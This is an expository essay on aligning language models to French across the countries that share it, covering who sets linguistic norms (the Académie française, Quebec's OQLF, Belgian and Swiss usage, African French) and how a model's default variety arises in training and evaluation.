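# Aligning language models to a language shared by many countries: French and the choice of norm

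## What does it mean to align a model to a language that many countries share?

French is an official language in more than twenty countries. The Organisation internationale de la Francophonie (OIF), the association of French-speaking states, put the number of speakers at over 321 million in 2022 (cited in *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus*, 2025). These speakers share a grammar and most of their vocabulary. But an official in Quebec City, a teacher in Dakar and a journalist in Brussels can each write French that is correct by local standards and still differ in their choice of words, forms of politeness, and assumptions about schools and courts.

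A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes French for all the countries that share the language. Alignment means making such a model behave as people want it to. Those people are at least easy to identify when a language has one standard and one country behind it, but not in the case of French. A developer who tries to make a model behave well "in French" has already adopted somebody's spelling, facts and manners as the standard, often without meaning to.

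### The vocabulary of shared languages

Linguists call French a pluricentric language, meaning that it has several centres, usually countries, each with its own standard or the beginnings of one. The linguist Michael Clyne gave a stricter definition in 1992, which *The history of the theory of pluricentricity* treats as a foundation of the field. He required each centre to have a national variety with at least some codified norms of its own, and how many French-speaking countries meet this requirement is debatable. English, Spanish, Portuguese and German are also pluricentric.

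A variety is any recognisable form of a language, and the word carries no judgement of worth. Senegalese French is a variety. OIF's *Dis-moi dix mots* (2016), a booklet on the words of the French-speaking world, explains that one of its words is *essencerie*, a petrol station, which people in France call a *station-service*. A standard variety is one that dictionaries and grammars record and that schools, offices and formal writing require. The best-known case is metropolitan French, the French of European France. Many speakers elsewhere also treat its educated Parisian form as the reference, a habit with roots in royal administration. People can easily mistake metropolitan French for the whole language. The translators of the OLDI Seed Corpus used the standard of France because they considered it the most widely recognised norm for formal writing, and their translation is called simply the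 "French" version.

Codification means recording a norm in dictionaries, grammars and official recommendations. Quebec has a government body for this, the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF), which coined *courriel* for email. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper on small models trained only on French, notes that the OQLF's recommendations are binding for public administration, education and commercial signs in the province.

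In the sociolinguist William Stewart's terms, an endonorm grows out of a community's own accepted usage, and an exonorm comes from another country. A civil servant in Montreal who writes *courriel* follows an endonorm. A teacher in Dakar who crossed out *essencerie* and wrote *station-service* above it would be applying an exonorm. Clyne observed that the centres of a pluricentric language are almost never equal, because one national variety, the dominant variety, carries more weight than the others at home and abroad. *The history of the theory of pluricentricity* describes French as an extreme case of this inequality, a pluricentric language with "a strong monocentric attitude".

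### How a model gets its French

A norm of French can enter a language model at each stage of its development, even though no one writes the rules of the language into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes these stages.

Developers first collect and filter a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how that text continues, and so picks up grammar, vocabulary and many facts. If most of the French text comes from one country, the model will be most likely to continue a French sentence the way people there would.

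A model at this stage can continue a text but does not reliably answer a request. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, trains it further on sample requests paired with good answers. The people who write these samples have to choose a word for seventy and a word for lunch, and the model learns from those choices too.

Preference tuning then trains the model to produce the answers that human raters, or a model of them, prefer. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, used this step to push models towards particular kinds of English. They used software to rewrite an existing collection of preferred answers with grammatical features of Australian, Indian or Northern British English. In one version of the training, they labelled the rewritten answer as preferred and the standard English original as rejected. Swapping the labels would train those features out, so the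 kind of English the model writes depends on who labels the answers.

Evaluating a finished model requires an answer key, which also reflects a particular country's norm. QFrBLiMP, a grammar test for Quebec French, takes its correct answers from the OQLF, which prefers *vérifier* where informal speakers in France say *checker*. A model that does badly on this test has failed to learn the OQLF's norm, as *Right Tool, Right Job* argues, but may still write acceptable French for a reader in Lyon. Likewise, a model that does badly on a test written in France may still write acceptable French for a reader in Quebec.

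These stages produce a default, which is what the model does when the user has given no sign of which variety or country they mean.

### Form, knowledge and values

Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match the knowledge, manners or values of a stated population. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) cites one definition that covers the beliefs, values and norms of a group of users, and a broader one that adds knowledge, art, law and custom. Stating the population is important, and Orlowski and colleagues complain that developers instead use nationality or language as a proxy for culture without saying what they are aligning to, and then count facts about landmarks and survey answers. The complaint is fair, and it applies especially to French, since the name of the language doesn't identify a single population. They also argue that cultural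 alignment exists only in a particular exchange, when the model responds to cues in what the user wrote. That claim is harder to apply, because a developer who has to choose one default for millions of people needs some measure that holds across exchanges, even a crude one.

"Aligned to French" can refer to the form of a model's language, its knowledge or its values. Form covers spelling, words, grammar and politeness. Knowledge covers institutions, law, idioms and daily life. Values show in answers to moral and political questions. This division roughly follows one that Orlowski and colleagues take from language-processing research.

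A model can match one country on one layer and a different country on another. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of 1,064 questions drawn from native sources in 11 language groups, tested 21 leading models and found that a model can perform well across languages yet know little about the cultures behind them. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared answers from Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's models with responses to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. As the models' language skills improved, their answers moved closer to those of real respondents in some languages, such as Portuguese, but followed no steady pattern in others. *CARTE* (2026), a test of regional knowledge, found that models know France's capital region better than its other regions, so a model aligned to France may mainly reflect Paris.

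### One request from five cities

Suppose a chatbot receives identical messages in French from fifteen-year-old girls in Paris, Montreal, Geneva, Dakar and Abidjan. Each girl wants help writing to her teacher. Her exam is 70 days away, she wants to meet the teacher *après le dîner*, and she asks how the examiners work out the final mark.

Differences in form can cause misunderstandings. In Paris, *dîner* is normally the evening meal. In Quebec, Switzerland and Belgium, it is the midday meal and *souper* is the evening meal, according to the OQLF's online dictionary entries for the two words. A model that defaults to Parisian usage could mistake a lunchtime appointment in Montreal for one at eight in the evening. The OQLF notes that several regions of France keep the older senses, so usage doesn't divide exactly along national borders.

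The model also has to choose between *soixante-dix* and *septante* if it writes "70" out in words or reads the letter aloud. *Documenter le système vigésimal et sa contrepartie décimale (70-80-90) en français* (Avanzi and Thibault, 2019) reports surveys of thousands of internet users in France, Switzerland and Belgium. In Geneva, 99% said they use *septante*, which most of France does not use. Montreal, Dakar and Abidjan count as Paris does. Eighty varies within Switzerland: the cantons of Vaud, Fribourg and Valais have *huitante*, but Geneva says *quatre-vingts*, like Paris. *Octante*, which many dictionaries assign to Belgium or Switzerland, has almost no users anywhere. A model with a single setting for "Swiss French" would therefore get Geneva wrong about half of the time on these two numbers, and one that relied on the dictionaries could give Swiss users *octante*.

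How the marks work is a matter of knowledge. In Paris the exam at the end of lower secondary school is the *diplôme national du brevet*. According to N'guia (2026), in *Diplôme national du brevet (DNB) 2026* for the French education ministry, coursework counts for 40% of the final mark from 2026 and the exam papers for 60%, instead of half each. In Dakar the pupil is preparing for the *brevet de fin d'études moyennes* (BFEM), which comes at the end of a four-year cycle, according to the country profile by France Éducation international (2025), a French public agency. In Abidjan the exam is the BEPC. The school systems in Montreal and Geneva award their own certificates. A model that explained the 40/60 split to the girl in Dakar would give her the wrong answer, even if its French was fluent and courteous.

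She is not an unusual user either, since the exams in Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal together draw nearly as many pupils as the French one. France had 834,000 candidates in June 2026. Côte d'Ivoire expected 606,583 for the written papers of the BEPC that year (Benin Web TV, *CEPE 2026 in Ivory Coast*, 2026), and Senegal had 190,896 for the BFEM in 2024 (SenePlus, *Plus de 190 000 candidats attendus au BFEM*, 2024).

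Her letter also has to address the teacher, which in Montreal is now a matter of regulation as well as manners. In July 2025 the Gazette officielle du Québec published a draft regulation, the *Règlement sur les règles de conduite au primaire et au secondaire*, requiring pupils to call school staff *vous* (the formal "you") and *madame* or *monsieur*. École du Versant (2025), a Quebec school, told parents that the rule applies in all public and private schools from 1 January 2026. The choice of pronoun belongs to form, but a model also needs the knowledge that the rule exists.

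If the girl then asks whether the rule is a good one, she is asking about values, and people in Quebec disagree. The education minister, Bernard Drainville, defended the rule as a show of respect for the teacher's status and function, in remarks quoted in CTV News' *New civility rules for Quebec schools*. A federation of parents' committees, the RCPAQ (2026), answered that *vous* doesn't guarantee respect and that staff should choose for themselves. A model cannot match "Montreal" on this question by presenting either side's opinion as the local view.

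Religion in school is a higher-stakes example. According to a summary for parents by École Georges-Vanier (2026), a Montreal school, Quebec law forbids everyone who works in a school or regularly provides services there, including volunteers, to wear religious signs. Bus drivers are exempt, as are staff who already held the same post on 19 March 2025. A model can state this rule correctly for Montreal without settling whether it is just to forbid a teacher to wear a headscarf. People in Dakar, Paris and Montreal may well divide differently over that question, and the French in which it is asked does not show whose judgement the pupil wants, or whether she wants one at all.

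### Understanding a variety and producing it

Almost everyone would agree that a model should understand a pupil in Geneva who writes *septante*. Whether it should use the word in its reply is a separate question. Painter and colleagues illustrate the difference with three customers asking about a late parcel in Indian, Northern British and Australian English. They observe that a current model understands all three but answers each in standard American English. Their experiments suggest that understanding a dialect and writing in it need separate tests, because the last stage of training visibly changed what the models wrote but barely changed their scores on benchmarks of dialect understanding. In French, even understanding is uneven. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) found that most models handle metropolitan idioms better than Quebec ones.

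Speakers are often less keen than one might expect for a model to write as they do. Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages, who were more interested in tools that accept dialect, especially spoken dialect, than in tools that produce it. For *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several varieties of English compared pairs of replies, and their comments show that they found some local features natural in a user's message but out of place in the model's. One annotator for Scottish English did not want the model to copy *ye* or *youse*. In *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), training examples that rewarded matching the user worked only in large amounts, and the model then also began to use dialect in replies to people who had written standard English. The paper leaves it to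 the speakers of a variety to decide whether a model should match it.

This evidence only partly applies to French, because most of it concerns dialects and informal speech. In Geneva, *septante* is the ordinary word for seventy, even in a letter to a school. A Genevan who reads *soixante-dix* in the model's draft has received another country's standard, whereas the Scottish annotator was asking for a more formal version of their own variety. The case for producing local forms is therefore stronger for standard varieties than the dialect surveys suggest, though it does not settle which form to use when the model cannot guess the user's country.

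Someone has to decide whose usage and whose preferences a model should follow, and the decision need not rest with the same person or institution for the spelling, the exam and the headscarf. A developer can let the answer depend on whatever text is most plentiful or on the raters it happens to hire. It can also defer to a language office, where one exists, or ask the user.

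## Who decides what counts as correct French?

No institution has legal authority over French in all the countries that share it. A government can set binding rules for its own ministries and schools, and people may follow a respected dictionary even where no government could make them. But most of the bodies with any influence took their idea of correct French from Paris.

### How Paris became the reference

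Parisian French had the prestige of the royal court before anyone wrote an official dictionary. Louis XIII legally established the Académie française in January 1635, and by 1639 it had its definitive forty members, according to its own chronology (2025). Under its statutes, which the Académie quotes in a presentation of its dictionary, the members' main task was to give the language "certain rules" and make it pure, eloquent and fit for the arts and sciences.

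The grammarian Claude Favre de Vaugelas directed work on the Académie française's dictionary from 1639 until he died in 1650. His model for the rules of French was good usage, which he defined in 1647 as the way the soundest part of the court spoke, in keeping with the way the soundest writers of the day wrote. The academy obtained a royal privilege to publish a dictionary in 1674, but the first edition didn't come out until 1694. Two competing dictionaries came out first, Richelet's in Geneva in 1680 and Furetière's in the Netherlands in 1690.

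Choices like Vaugelas's become hard to see once a standard is in place. The sociolinguist Philippe Blanchet explains why in his chapter of *La Langue française dans le monde* (2026), the OIF's four-yearly report on French. No form is inherently better than another. Those who set a norm model it on the habits of one part of the population, usually in one place, and the result then passes for neutral and universal. Blanchet quotes a 1956 pronunciation manual that still located the norm in "the careful conversation of cultivated Parisians".

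Schools spread this standard beyond cultivated Parisians. In France, compulsory primary education from the 1880s brought it to children who spoke Breton or Occitan at home. Colonial schools in Africa banned local languages and dismissed them as "dialects", according to the same OIF report. Independence did not produce rival authorities on French. *The history of the theory of pluricentricity* contrasts this with the British case, and notes that outside France only French Canada had a dictionary of its own variety before the early 1980s.

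In *La norme du français*, the Belgian linguist Jean-Marie Klinkenberg (2007) also attributes France's influence to publishing and population. Paris hosts nearly all the institutions that govern literary and intellectual life in French. The people of Britain, Spain and Portugal are now small minorities among speakers of their languages, but France keeps a decisive weight because only a minority of the world's French speakers are native speakers. The OIF's latest figures support this last point. Using a new method that includes more young schoolchildren, it estimates that there are 396 million French speakers, of whom only about 90 million are native. But 65% of all French speakers live in Africa, so France's weight no longer comes from its share of the total.

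In everyday life, people probably settle more arguments about French with a commercial dictionary from Paris, such as the *Petit Larousse*, than by turning to the Académie. These dictionaries have added more words from outside France, though editors in Paris still chose which ones. Klinkenberg counts about 300 Belgian words added in 1989 to the *Petit Larousse*, which until then had fewer than a hundred, and some 200 more in 1998, including everyday ones such as *kot*, a student's room.

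### What the Académie can and cannot enforce

The Académie française has much narrower legal powers than it claims in an introduction to its statutes, where it calls itself the judge of the language "in essence and in law".

The main limit comes from the Conseil constitutionnel's *94-345 DC* (1994), a ruling by France's constitutional court on a bill that would have obliged companies and broadcasters to use official French terms in place of foreign ones. The judges accepted that parliament could require the use of French in certain settings and impose official terminology on public bodies and on private ones performing a public service. But they ruled that it could not impose particular words on anyone else, including radio and television stations, because freedom of expression covers the choice of words. A French newspaper may therefore write *email*, while a ministry has to use the official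 term.

The Académie does have a say in those official terms. *L'enrichissement de la langue française* (2016), from France's state language office, the Délégation générale à la langue française et aux langues de France (DGLFLF), describes the procedure. Groups of volunteer experts in the ministries propose a term, a nineteen-member commission examines it, and the Académie must agree before the term can appear in the government's official journal. This amounts to a veto, but mostly over technical vocabulary. The commission leaves the general language to dictionary makers.

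Spelling rules can change without the Académie taking the lead. When simplified spellings from 1990 were about to enter French school programmes, the Académie française (2016) stated that the reform had not originated with it. The text came from a separate government council. Klinkenberg observed in 2007 that the new spellings had caught on mainly in Belgium and Switzerland.

Something similar happened with feminine job titles. Quebec adopted measures to promote them in 1979, and France followed with a circular in 1986 that had little effect. Klinkenberg thinks this was probably the first time in the institutional history of French that France lagged behind. The Académie has since grudgingly accepted feminine titles. According to its text, as quoted in Le Quotidien du médecin's *Féminisation des noms de métiers*, it still sees grounds to keep the masculine for *auteur* (author), and perhaps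 for *médecin* (doctor).

The Académie française's own dictionary is not binding, and new editions take a long time. The eighth was complete in 1935 and the ninth only in 2024. The Académie began a tenth in 2025 and put the first 633 words online in June 2026, saying it wanted to pay attention to French in every country where people speak it. The ninth edition already included words from the wider French-speaking world if they were likely to enrich the common language. That condition is demanding, and Senegal's *essencerie* could fail it because speakers in France already have *station-service* for the same thing.

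The Académie has no power over private speech even in France, so a developer who treated it as the final judge of a model's French would be giving it more authority than it has there.

### Quebec's own authority

Quebec has gone furthest in building an alternative. Its language office, the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF), runs a term bank, the *Grand dictionnaire terminologique*, and a usage guide, the *Banque de dépannage linguistique*, which answers questions about grammar, punctuation and borrowings from English. Users can search both through one website, and millions consult them each year, according to an OQLF press release (2023).

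Only some of the advice from the Office québécois de la langue française is binding, according to the office's own policy document (2004). When the office *recommends* a term, it encourages people to use it, but even the administration may decline. When it *standardises* a term, the term becomes compulsory from the day it appears in the province's official gazette. The obligation covers the administration's own texts, signs and contracts, along with French-language teaching materials that the education minister approves. Quebec has amended its language charter since 2004, so the details may have changed. *Right Tool, Right Job*, however, treats the office's recommendations as binding. The distinction matters for anyone who builds a test on the office's advice, since much of that advice is guidance that an ordinary Quebecer is free to ignore.

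The office still had to decide which French to promote. In 1969 it approved a few dozen "Canadianisms of good quality", a list that makes sense only if the French of France is the norm and local words are exceptions. Hélène Cajolet-Laganière traces the history from that list to *Usito*, an online dictionary that since 2014 has described a standard Quebec French with its own vocabulary, word forms and typography. She is one of the dictionary's directors, so she is not a neutral source. The public does seem to want such a dictionary. Correspondance's *Le Dictionnaire de la langue française* (2018) reports a survey of more than 800 people in six regions of Quebec, conducted before work on the dictionary began. They mainly wanted guidance on good usage, with accepted and criticised forms judged by a "Quebec standard".

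Others, including Lionel Meney, the linguist who wrote *Le français québécois entre réalité et idéologie*, reject a separate norm for Quebec. They hold that educated Quebecers already write an international standard French, and that a separate norm would give colloquial local usage a status it does not have in serious writing. In their view, the OQLF should help Quebecers master the language they share with France.

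The two sides had already clashed over the *Dictionnaire québécois d'aujourd'hui* of 1992. Klinkenberg recounts that its editors left Quebec words unmarked, treating them as plain French, just as Parisian dictionaries treat Parisian words. They also included vulgar terms, with too little warning according to critics, who accused them of helping to degrade the language. *Usito* avoids part of this problem by labelling words typical of France as well as words typical of Quebec. The same approach would work well for training data, where text from France often has no label.

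### Belgium and Switzerland

Belgium and French-speaking Switzerland have no comparable norm-setting office, and for a long time their own experts were the strictest defenders of Parisian usage. Belgium produced *Le Bon Usage*, the best-known grammar of French, and two popular books of the 1970s called *Chasse aux belgicismes* ("hunting Belgianisms"), which argued that people in France would not understand the local word. Klinkenberg points out that a word that might puzzle a Parisian is not a mistake when one Belgian says it to another. Swiss purists liked to blame local forms on German, often wrongly.

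Klinkenberg attributes this severity to linguistic insecurity, the feeling of speakers who know the prestigious norm well and are aware that their own speech departs from it. When the *Petit Larousse* added Belgian words in 1989, some Belgian journalists thanked it as if it had made the words legal. By 1998, the press hardly noticed a new batch. Yet surveys from the period found that Belgians who rejected French superiority and accepted some of their own distinctive traits still named Paris as the place where people speak the language best.

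### Local norms around a Parisian pivot

Blanchet compares the result to a galaxy in which local norms orbit the Parisian one. He distinguishes prescriptive norms, which authorities set, from descriptive norms, which people follow in daily speech without thinking about them. Descriptive norms exist wherever French is spoken, but he writes that the only prescriptive alternatives to the Parisian norm are in Quebec, Belgium and Switzerland, and even those are secondary. Countries of the South have found it much harder to establish institutional norms, although usage there is no less settled, as the case of African French will show.

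At their summit in Djerba, Tunisia, in November 2022, the governments of the French-speaking world adopted the OIF's *Déclaration sur la langue française dans la diversité linguistique de la Francophonie* (2022). In article 5, the states where French is both an official language and a language of teaching commit to promoting the evolution of "the linguistic norm" in their regions, so that it takes account of national or regional contributions.

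The promise is vague. It refers to "the norm" in the singular, and a government could honour it either by developing its own standard or by contributing a few words to a common one. Enforcement is also mild, with no penalties. Every four years the OIF proposes a review to a quarter of its members, and a committee then recommends support. In cases of serious and repeated failure, the organisation's permanent council may invite the government concerned to take part in the review. In article 20 the governments also commit to developing language technology for French, but they do not specify whose French it should handle.

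Fifteen years earlier, Klinkenberg had given reasons to distrust such openness, and Blanchet applies them to Djerba. Klinkenberg argues that French culture is unusually centralised. He compares it to a solar system in which the outlying communities deal with the centre and hardly at all with one another, so that a Belgian and a Senegalese writer tend to meet through Paris. He also describes a habit of treating the language as a single thing with its own "genius", which hides its real variety. Institutions reinforce this by speaking of "French" in the singular when they mean the official variety of one state. Recognising local varieties may then be only "a late repentance" with purely symbolic effect. Ten years later, in *La francophonie comme idéologie* (2017), he was still examining what keeps French from being a genuine language of diversity.

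His evidence comes largely from Belgium, and some of it counts against his argument, since he also documents the spread of feminine titles from the periphery of the French-speaking world and Larousse's change of position. A fair test of the Djerba promise would be whether a teacher in Abidjan may now accept a word that her predecessor had to cross out. Philippe Humbert's *Documenter les variations du français pour mieux promouvoir l'enseignement de la norme* (2023) gives little reason to think she may. It studies the OIF's own reports on the language and argues, as its title indicates, that the organisation documents variation to better promote the teaching of the norm in Africa.

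### How other shared languages organise authority

The Académie alone does not explain this, since Spanish has far more academies than French and a different outcome. Former Spanish colonies began founding their own academies in 1871, starting with Colombia and Ecuador. At first this did little for local usage. According to *The history of the theory of pluricentricity*, most nineteenth-century dictionaries of American Spanish listed national words as "barbarisms" to avoid. The work dates the end of that attitude to 2010, when the academies jointly published a *Diccionario de americanismos*. Spanish now has shared codification, in which bodies from many countries endorse the same dictionaries and grammars. A national academy can therefore spend more than a century defending another country's norm, and Quebec's office began with much the same attitude.

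Portuguese has two established standards, one European and one Brazilian. By the end of the nineteenth century, Brazilians were publishing grammars and dictionaries with a clear preference for their own norm. The countries share a treaty, the spelling agreement of 1990, which unifies most spellings but allows two where pronunciation differs, such as *António* in Portugal and *Antônio* in Brazil. The agreement does not cover grammar or vocabulary, so a model that followed it exactly would still have to choose between the two countries' words for a bus or a train.

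English has no academy, and dictionary editors set most of its norms. Noah Webster published his first dictionary in 1806, openly aiming to set American English apart from British. Australia got the *Macquarie Dictionary* in 1981, and Canada and New Zealand have their own Oxford dictionaries. This arrangement needs no treaty, but it needs enough buyers, or a patron, to pay for the lexicography. The United States and Brazil also outgrew their former colonial powers in population, and most of their people spoke the language natively. No French-speaking country outside France is in that position, so the Spanish model of joint authorship looks more promising for French than the English one. The Spanish model would require the OIF's members to fund dictionary work in places that have never had any.

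### Countries or regions?

The discussion so far has treated the country as the natural unit, but some linguists dispute that. The argument began over German, which is official in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

One side defends pluricentricity. Michael Clyne warned that people in dominant countries tend to mistake other nations' standards for regional variation because they overlook what those standards mean to their users. Rudolf Muhr, the Austrian linguist who wrote *The history of the theory of pluricentricity*, builds on this but defines a pluricentric language more loosely than Clyne did, so that a country can count as a centre even if nobody has codified its norms. Stefan Dollinger, in *The Pluricentricity Debate* (2019), sees no reason to treat Austrian German differently from Canadian English, which few linguists would call a mere regional variety of American English even though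 the two share most of their features.

The other side calls German "pluriareal". Norbert Richard Wolf and Hermann Scheuringer, both of Austrian origin, argued in the 1990s that nations cannot be linguistic centres, because usage overlaps across borders and varies within them. Stephan Elspaß and others took up the idea in the 2000s, and a large project on variation in German grammar followed. Much everyday usage supports them. Saturday, for example, is *Samstag* in Austria, Switzerland and southern Germany, but often *Sonnabend* in northern and eastern Germany, so the dividing line runs through Germany itself. Muhr replies that the theory demotes national varieties to regional ones. He adds that Spanish-speaking countries also border one another, and nobody denies that they have national varieties. He reports that his own study of a 19-billion-word corpus refuted the pluriareal claim, but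 he is a party to the dispute and his account of his opponents is not neutral.

The two camps are partly measuring different things. Counts of who says what often group speakers by region, while laws, schoolbooks and a sense of belonging group them by country. French shows both patterns. *Septante* and the midday *dîner* are used across national borders, but the OQLF's standardised terms stop at Quebec's border.

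Developers already take a side when they sort their data, because the usual language tags join a language to a country, as in fr-CH for Swiss French or fr-CA for Canadian French. On the pluricentric view, this is roughly right, at least for official documents, newspapers and schoolbooks, and the priority is to collect enough text for each country, including the small ones. Someone who accepts the pluriareal view would record the writer's origin more precisely and let a word belong to several places. This suits casual speech better but needs much more data per place. Without that data, the small varieties could be absorbed into the largest one, as Muhr fears.

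Neither kind of label records which norm a writer was following. An official letter from Dakar may follow Parisian usage strictly, and a model trained on a thousand such letters labelled "Senegalese French" would learn Parisian French. The tag fr-CA also groups Quebec with Acadian communities in New Brunswick, where the OQLF has no authority. A more useful label would give the place, the kind of text and, if known, the standard the writer meant to follow.

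## Does French in Africa have norms of its own?

In most of francophone Africa, people who write French aim for the standard they learned at school, which came from France. Many of them speak differently, in ways regular enough that their neighbours don't notice. Linguists have recorded these habits since the 1950s but still disagree about whether they amount to norms. Few speakers claim to have their own variety of French.

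### French beside other languages

French came to Africa with colonial administrations and schools, and most people there still learn it in class, alongside one or more African languages. How much they use it afterwards depends largely on which other languages they share. *La langue française à géométrie variable dans les villes d'Afrique* (Bougma and Marcoux, 2022) draws on surveys from nearly twenty cities, in which the polling company Kantar-TNS asked people how well they knew French and what they spoke at home and at work.

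In Dakar, the capital of Senegal, people rated their own French as weak, and Wolof dominated at home and at work. Bougma and Marcoux suggest that people who already share Wolof have little reason to speak French to each other. French is Senegal's only official language, but the OIF reports that Wolof is now used in schools, government offices and broadcasting, which once operated in French. Dakar Wolof contains many French words, so a chatbot there may well receive Wolof sentences with some French in them as often as French sentences with some Wolof.

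Abidjan, in Côte d'Ivoire, has no African language that nearly everyone shares, so neighbours, colleagues and even spouses speak French with each other. In a survey for the OIF, described below, 34% of Ivorian respondents called French their mother tongue, compared with an average of 13% across the countries surveyed.

Douala, in Cameroon, resembles Abidjan in this respect. Cameroon has 273 living indigenous languages, two official ones (French and English) and a widely spoken Pidgin English. *État des lieux de la recherche sur le français en Afrique* (Boutin, 2019) cites a study of people who sell traditional medicines on the buses out of Douala. They switch between French, Pidgin, Ewondo, Bulu, Basaa and other languages to catch passengers' attention and win their trust.

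Residents of Kinshasa, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that they spoke, understood, read and wrote French very well, but Lingala was their first language at home and at work, so the city fits neither pattern. People in the cities of the Maghreb rated their French as average or poor and used almost only the local form of Arabic in daily life. French has no official status in Morocco, but Moroccans need it for scientific studies and many careers.

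Respondents rated their own ability in these surveys, and those in Kinshasa may have used a different standard from those in Dakar. The surveys also leave out the countryside, where people use French less. Still, the differences between cities are large enough to make a single "African French" setting in a model doubtful, since it would cover both a city where families speak French at home and one where people seldom speak it outside school and the office.

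### Standard, popular and mixed speech

Usage also varies within a single city. In a formal setting, an educated person in Abidjan who reports a theft might say *La fille m'a subtilisé mon argent*, "the girl stole my money", which follows standard French grammar. In popular Ivorian French, the same complaint can become *Fille-là a prend mon l'argent*. The *-là* after the noun replaces the article before it, the verb keeps its present-tense form, and the article in *l'argent* has fused with the noun. In Nouchi, the mixed urban speech of Abidjan, it is *La go a momo mon pia*. The grammatical words (*la*, *a*, *mon*) are still French, but *go*, *momo* and *pia* are slang for "girl", "steal" and "money".

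Nouchi started among young people with little schooling. Maurer's *Conclusion générale* summarises a study by Gérard Kouassi Akaba, who calls it the youngest of three varieties in Côte d'Ivoire, after popular French and Ivorian French. Akaba questioned 197 people in Abidjan about Nouchi's place in family life, and the choice of topic is a sign of how far Nouchi has spread. Boutin adds that it helps newcomers to the city fit in.

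Camfranglais is the Cameroonian counterpart, a mixture of French, English, Pidgin and local languages common in towns. A hit by the Cameroonian rapper Koppo has the line *Si tu vois ma go, dis-lui que je go* ("If you see my girl, tell her I'm going"). The first *go* is a noun meaning "girl", also used in Nouchi, and the second is the English verb. Linguists have not settled whether such speech is slang, a habit of switching between languages or the start of a new language. Boutin warns against declaring new languages too quickly, because the mixtures vary so much between speakers and occasions.

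Much local French is standard usage rather than slang, and it can appear in a newspaper or a letter to an official even if a reader in Lyon has to guess at the meaning. *Chicotter*, to whip or beat, usually a child, occurs in at least ten African countries, and educated people in Abidjan now use it in formal language. In Senegal, *essencerie* is an ordinary word for a petrol station.

A model that answers a request for "Ivorian French" with *go* and *pia* has therefore chosen the wrong register, as if it had answered a request for British English with Cockney rhyming slang. People in Abidjan replace *go* with *fille* in formal settings or when they talk to French speakers from abroad.

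The mistake is easy to make because slang is the most noticeable part of local usage. Boutin notes that European linguists in particular concentrated on popular French, and that youth speech in rap and on the internet has since attracted much study. A developer who searched for text described as "African French" could easily collect far more song lyrics than court judgments.

The label "popular" is also misleading because it suggests the speech of the poor or the unschooled. According to Boutin, by the 1980s many educated people in Côte d'Ivoire and Burkina Faso spoke popular French whenever the situation didn't call for international French. The linguist Jérémie Kouadio N'Guessan compared popular French with texts by Ivorians and found that it overlapped with everyday French at many points. In Cameroon, Paul Zang Zang argued in 1991 that the country's French was a geographical variety, not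 a low level of the language. The same person may use several of these forms in a day, so the occasion predicts which form they use better than their social class does.

### From lists of words to the idea of a norm

The first studies aimed to improve the teaching of the standard French of France. The centres for applied linguistics in Dakar, founded in 1963, and Abidjan, founded in 1966, compared local French with that standard. Researchers looked for errors that pupils carried over from African languages.

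A larger project grew out of meetings in Abidjan, Lomé and Kinshasa between 1974 and 1976. Nineteen researchers and 35 collaborators compiled the *Inventaire des particularités lexicales du français en Afrique noire* (inventory of the lexical particularities of French in Black Africa), published in 1983. In Maurer's reading of the title, an "inventory" gathers isolated facts as an entomologist gathers insects, and "particularities" implies that there is one French, which has become a little strange in an exotic place.

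The collecting nevertheless changed how linguists saw the matter. Once they had set aside learners' errors, Maurer writes, they were left with features that were fairly stable, frequent and widespread, and that people with a good command of French did not regard as mistakes. These criteria are a good working test for a norm, and applying them does not require an academy. Many of the features turned up in several countries, which is why the inventory became one book instead of ten or fifteen national ones.

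A list of words, however, doesn't show who uses each word or in what situations. Maurer makes this criticism of a 2007 book on French in the Republic of Congo, which put 3,500 lexical variants under a single label. A model that learned its Congolese French from such a list would learn the words but not which ones to avoid in a job application.

A. Nyembwe Ntita, who updated the inventory in 1992 for Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, proposed a three-way distinction that researchers still use. French *in* the Congo is a language foreign to local life that people must learn exactly as it is. French *of* the Congo shows the effects of contact with the country's languages and cultures. *Congolese French* is becoming independent of European French. The distinction would help to sort training data that a country tag groups together, such as a law textbook from Paris held in Kinshasa,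 a local radio debate and a novel in a deliberately Congolese style.

The idea of an endogenous norm (or endonorm) in African French owes most to the French linguist Gabriel Manessy. As Boutin explains it, a widely shared habit counts as such a norm only if at least part of the population also wants it as a model.

In 1979, Manessy divided African French into a high form for elites, a middle one for people with schooling and a low one for people who had picked up the language informally. Boutin thinks this division did lasting harm because it encouraged scholars, and later the public, to think of all African French as familiar or vulgar, and to suppose that African languages influenced only the low form.

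Manessy's later account, which Maurer quotes, is more careful. He advised against looking for the endogenous norm mainly in grammatical deviations, because these may come from incomplete learning or from speech being freer than writing. He looked for it in how people reason, express themselves and address others while leaving the grammar essentially intact. For example, Bernard Mulo Farenkia studied ten set phrases that Cameroonians use to praise someone, and Maurer attributes their distinctiveness to a different way of relating to other people, not to interference from another language. A model could therefore make no mistakes in agreement or accents and still compliment people the way a Parisian would.

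The concept of an endogenous norm had a cool reception in Africa at first, and most of the early writers on it were French. Ivorian researchers later adopted it, and some people in Côte d'Ivoire called publicly for official recognition of the local norm. But in 2019 Boutin saw no sign that any endogenous norm was being turned into an official standard. She reports that some Africans regard the attempt as even more alienating than accepting a European language with its European norm. This is understandable, because a pupil who has to learn French to deal with the wider world gains little from a certificate in a version that the wider world might not accept.

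Many African linguists would also rather work on African languages, which have had far less support from schools and governments. Boutin herself concludes that studying French alone in such multilingual places is artificial. The lack of codification is therefore partly a choice about how to use scarce time and money.

Some reference works do exist, including the *Dictionnaire des francophones*, a free online dictionary that users can contribute to, with more than 500,000 terms and expressions from five continents. Maurer considers it a real advance on the inventory because a dictionary gives words legitimacy, while a list only records them. The OIF's language observatory was more reserved in 2022, when it found the dictionary mainly descriptive, still incomplete and hard to use for comparing words. A teacher in Abidjan can look up a local word in it but would struggle to use it as a standard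 for marking an essay.

### What speakers said about their own French

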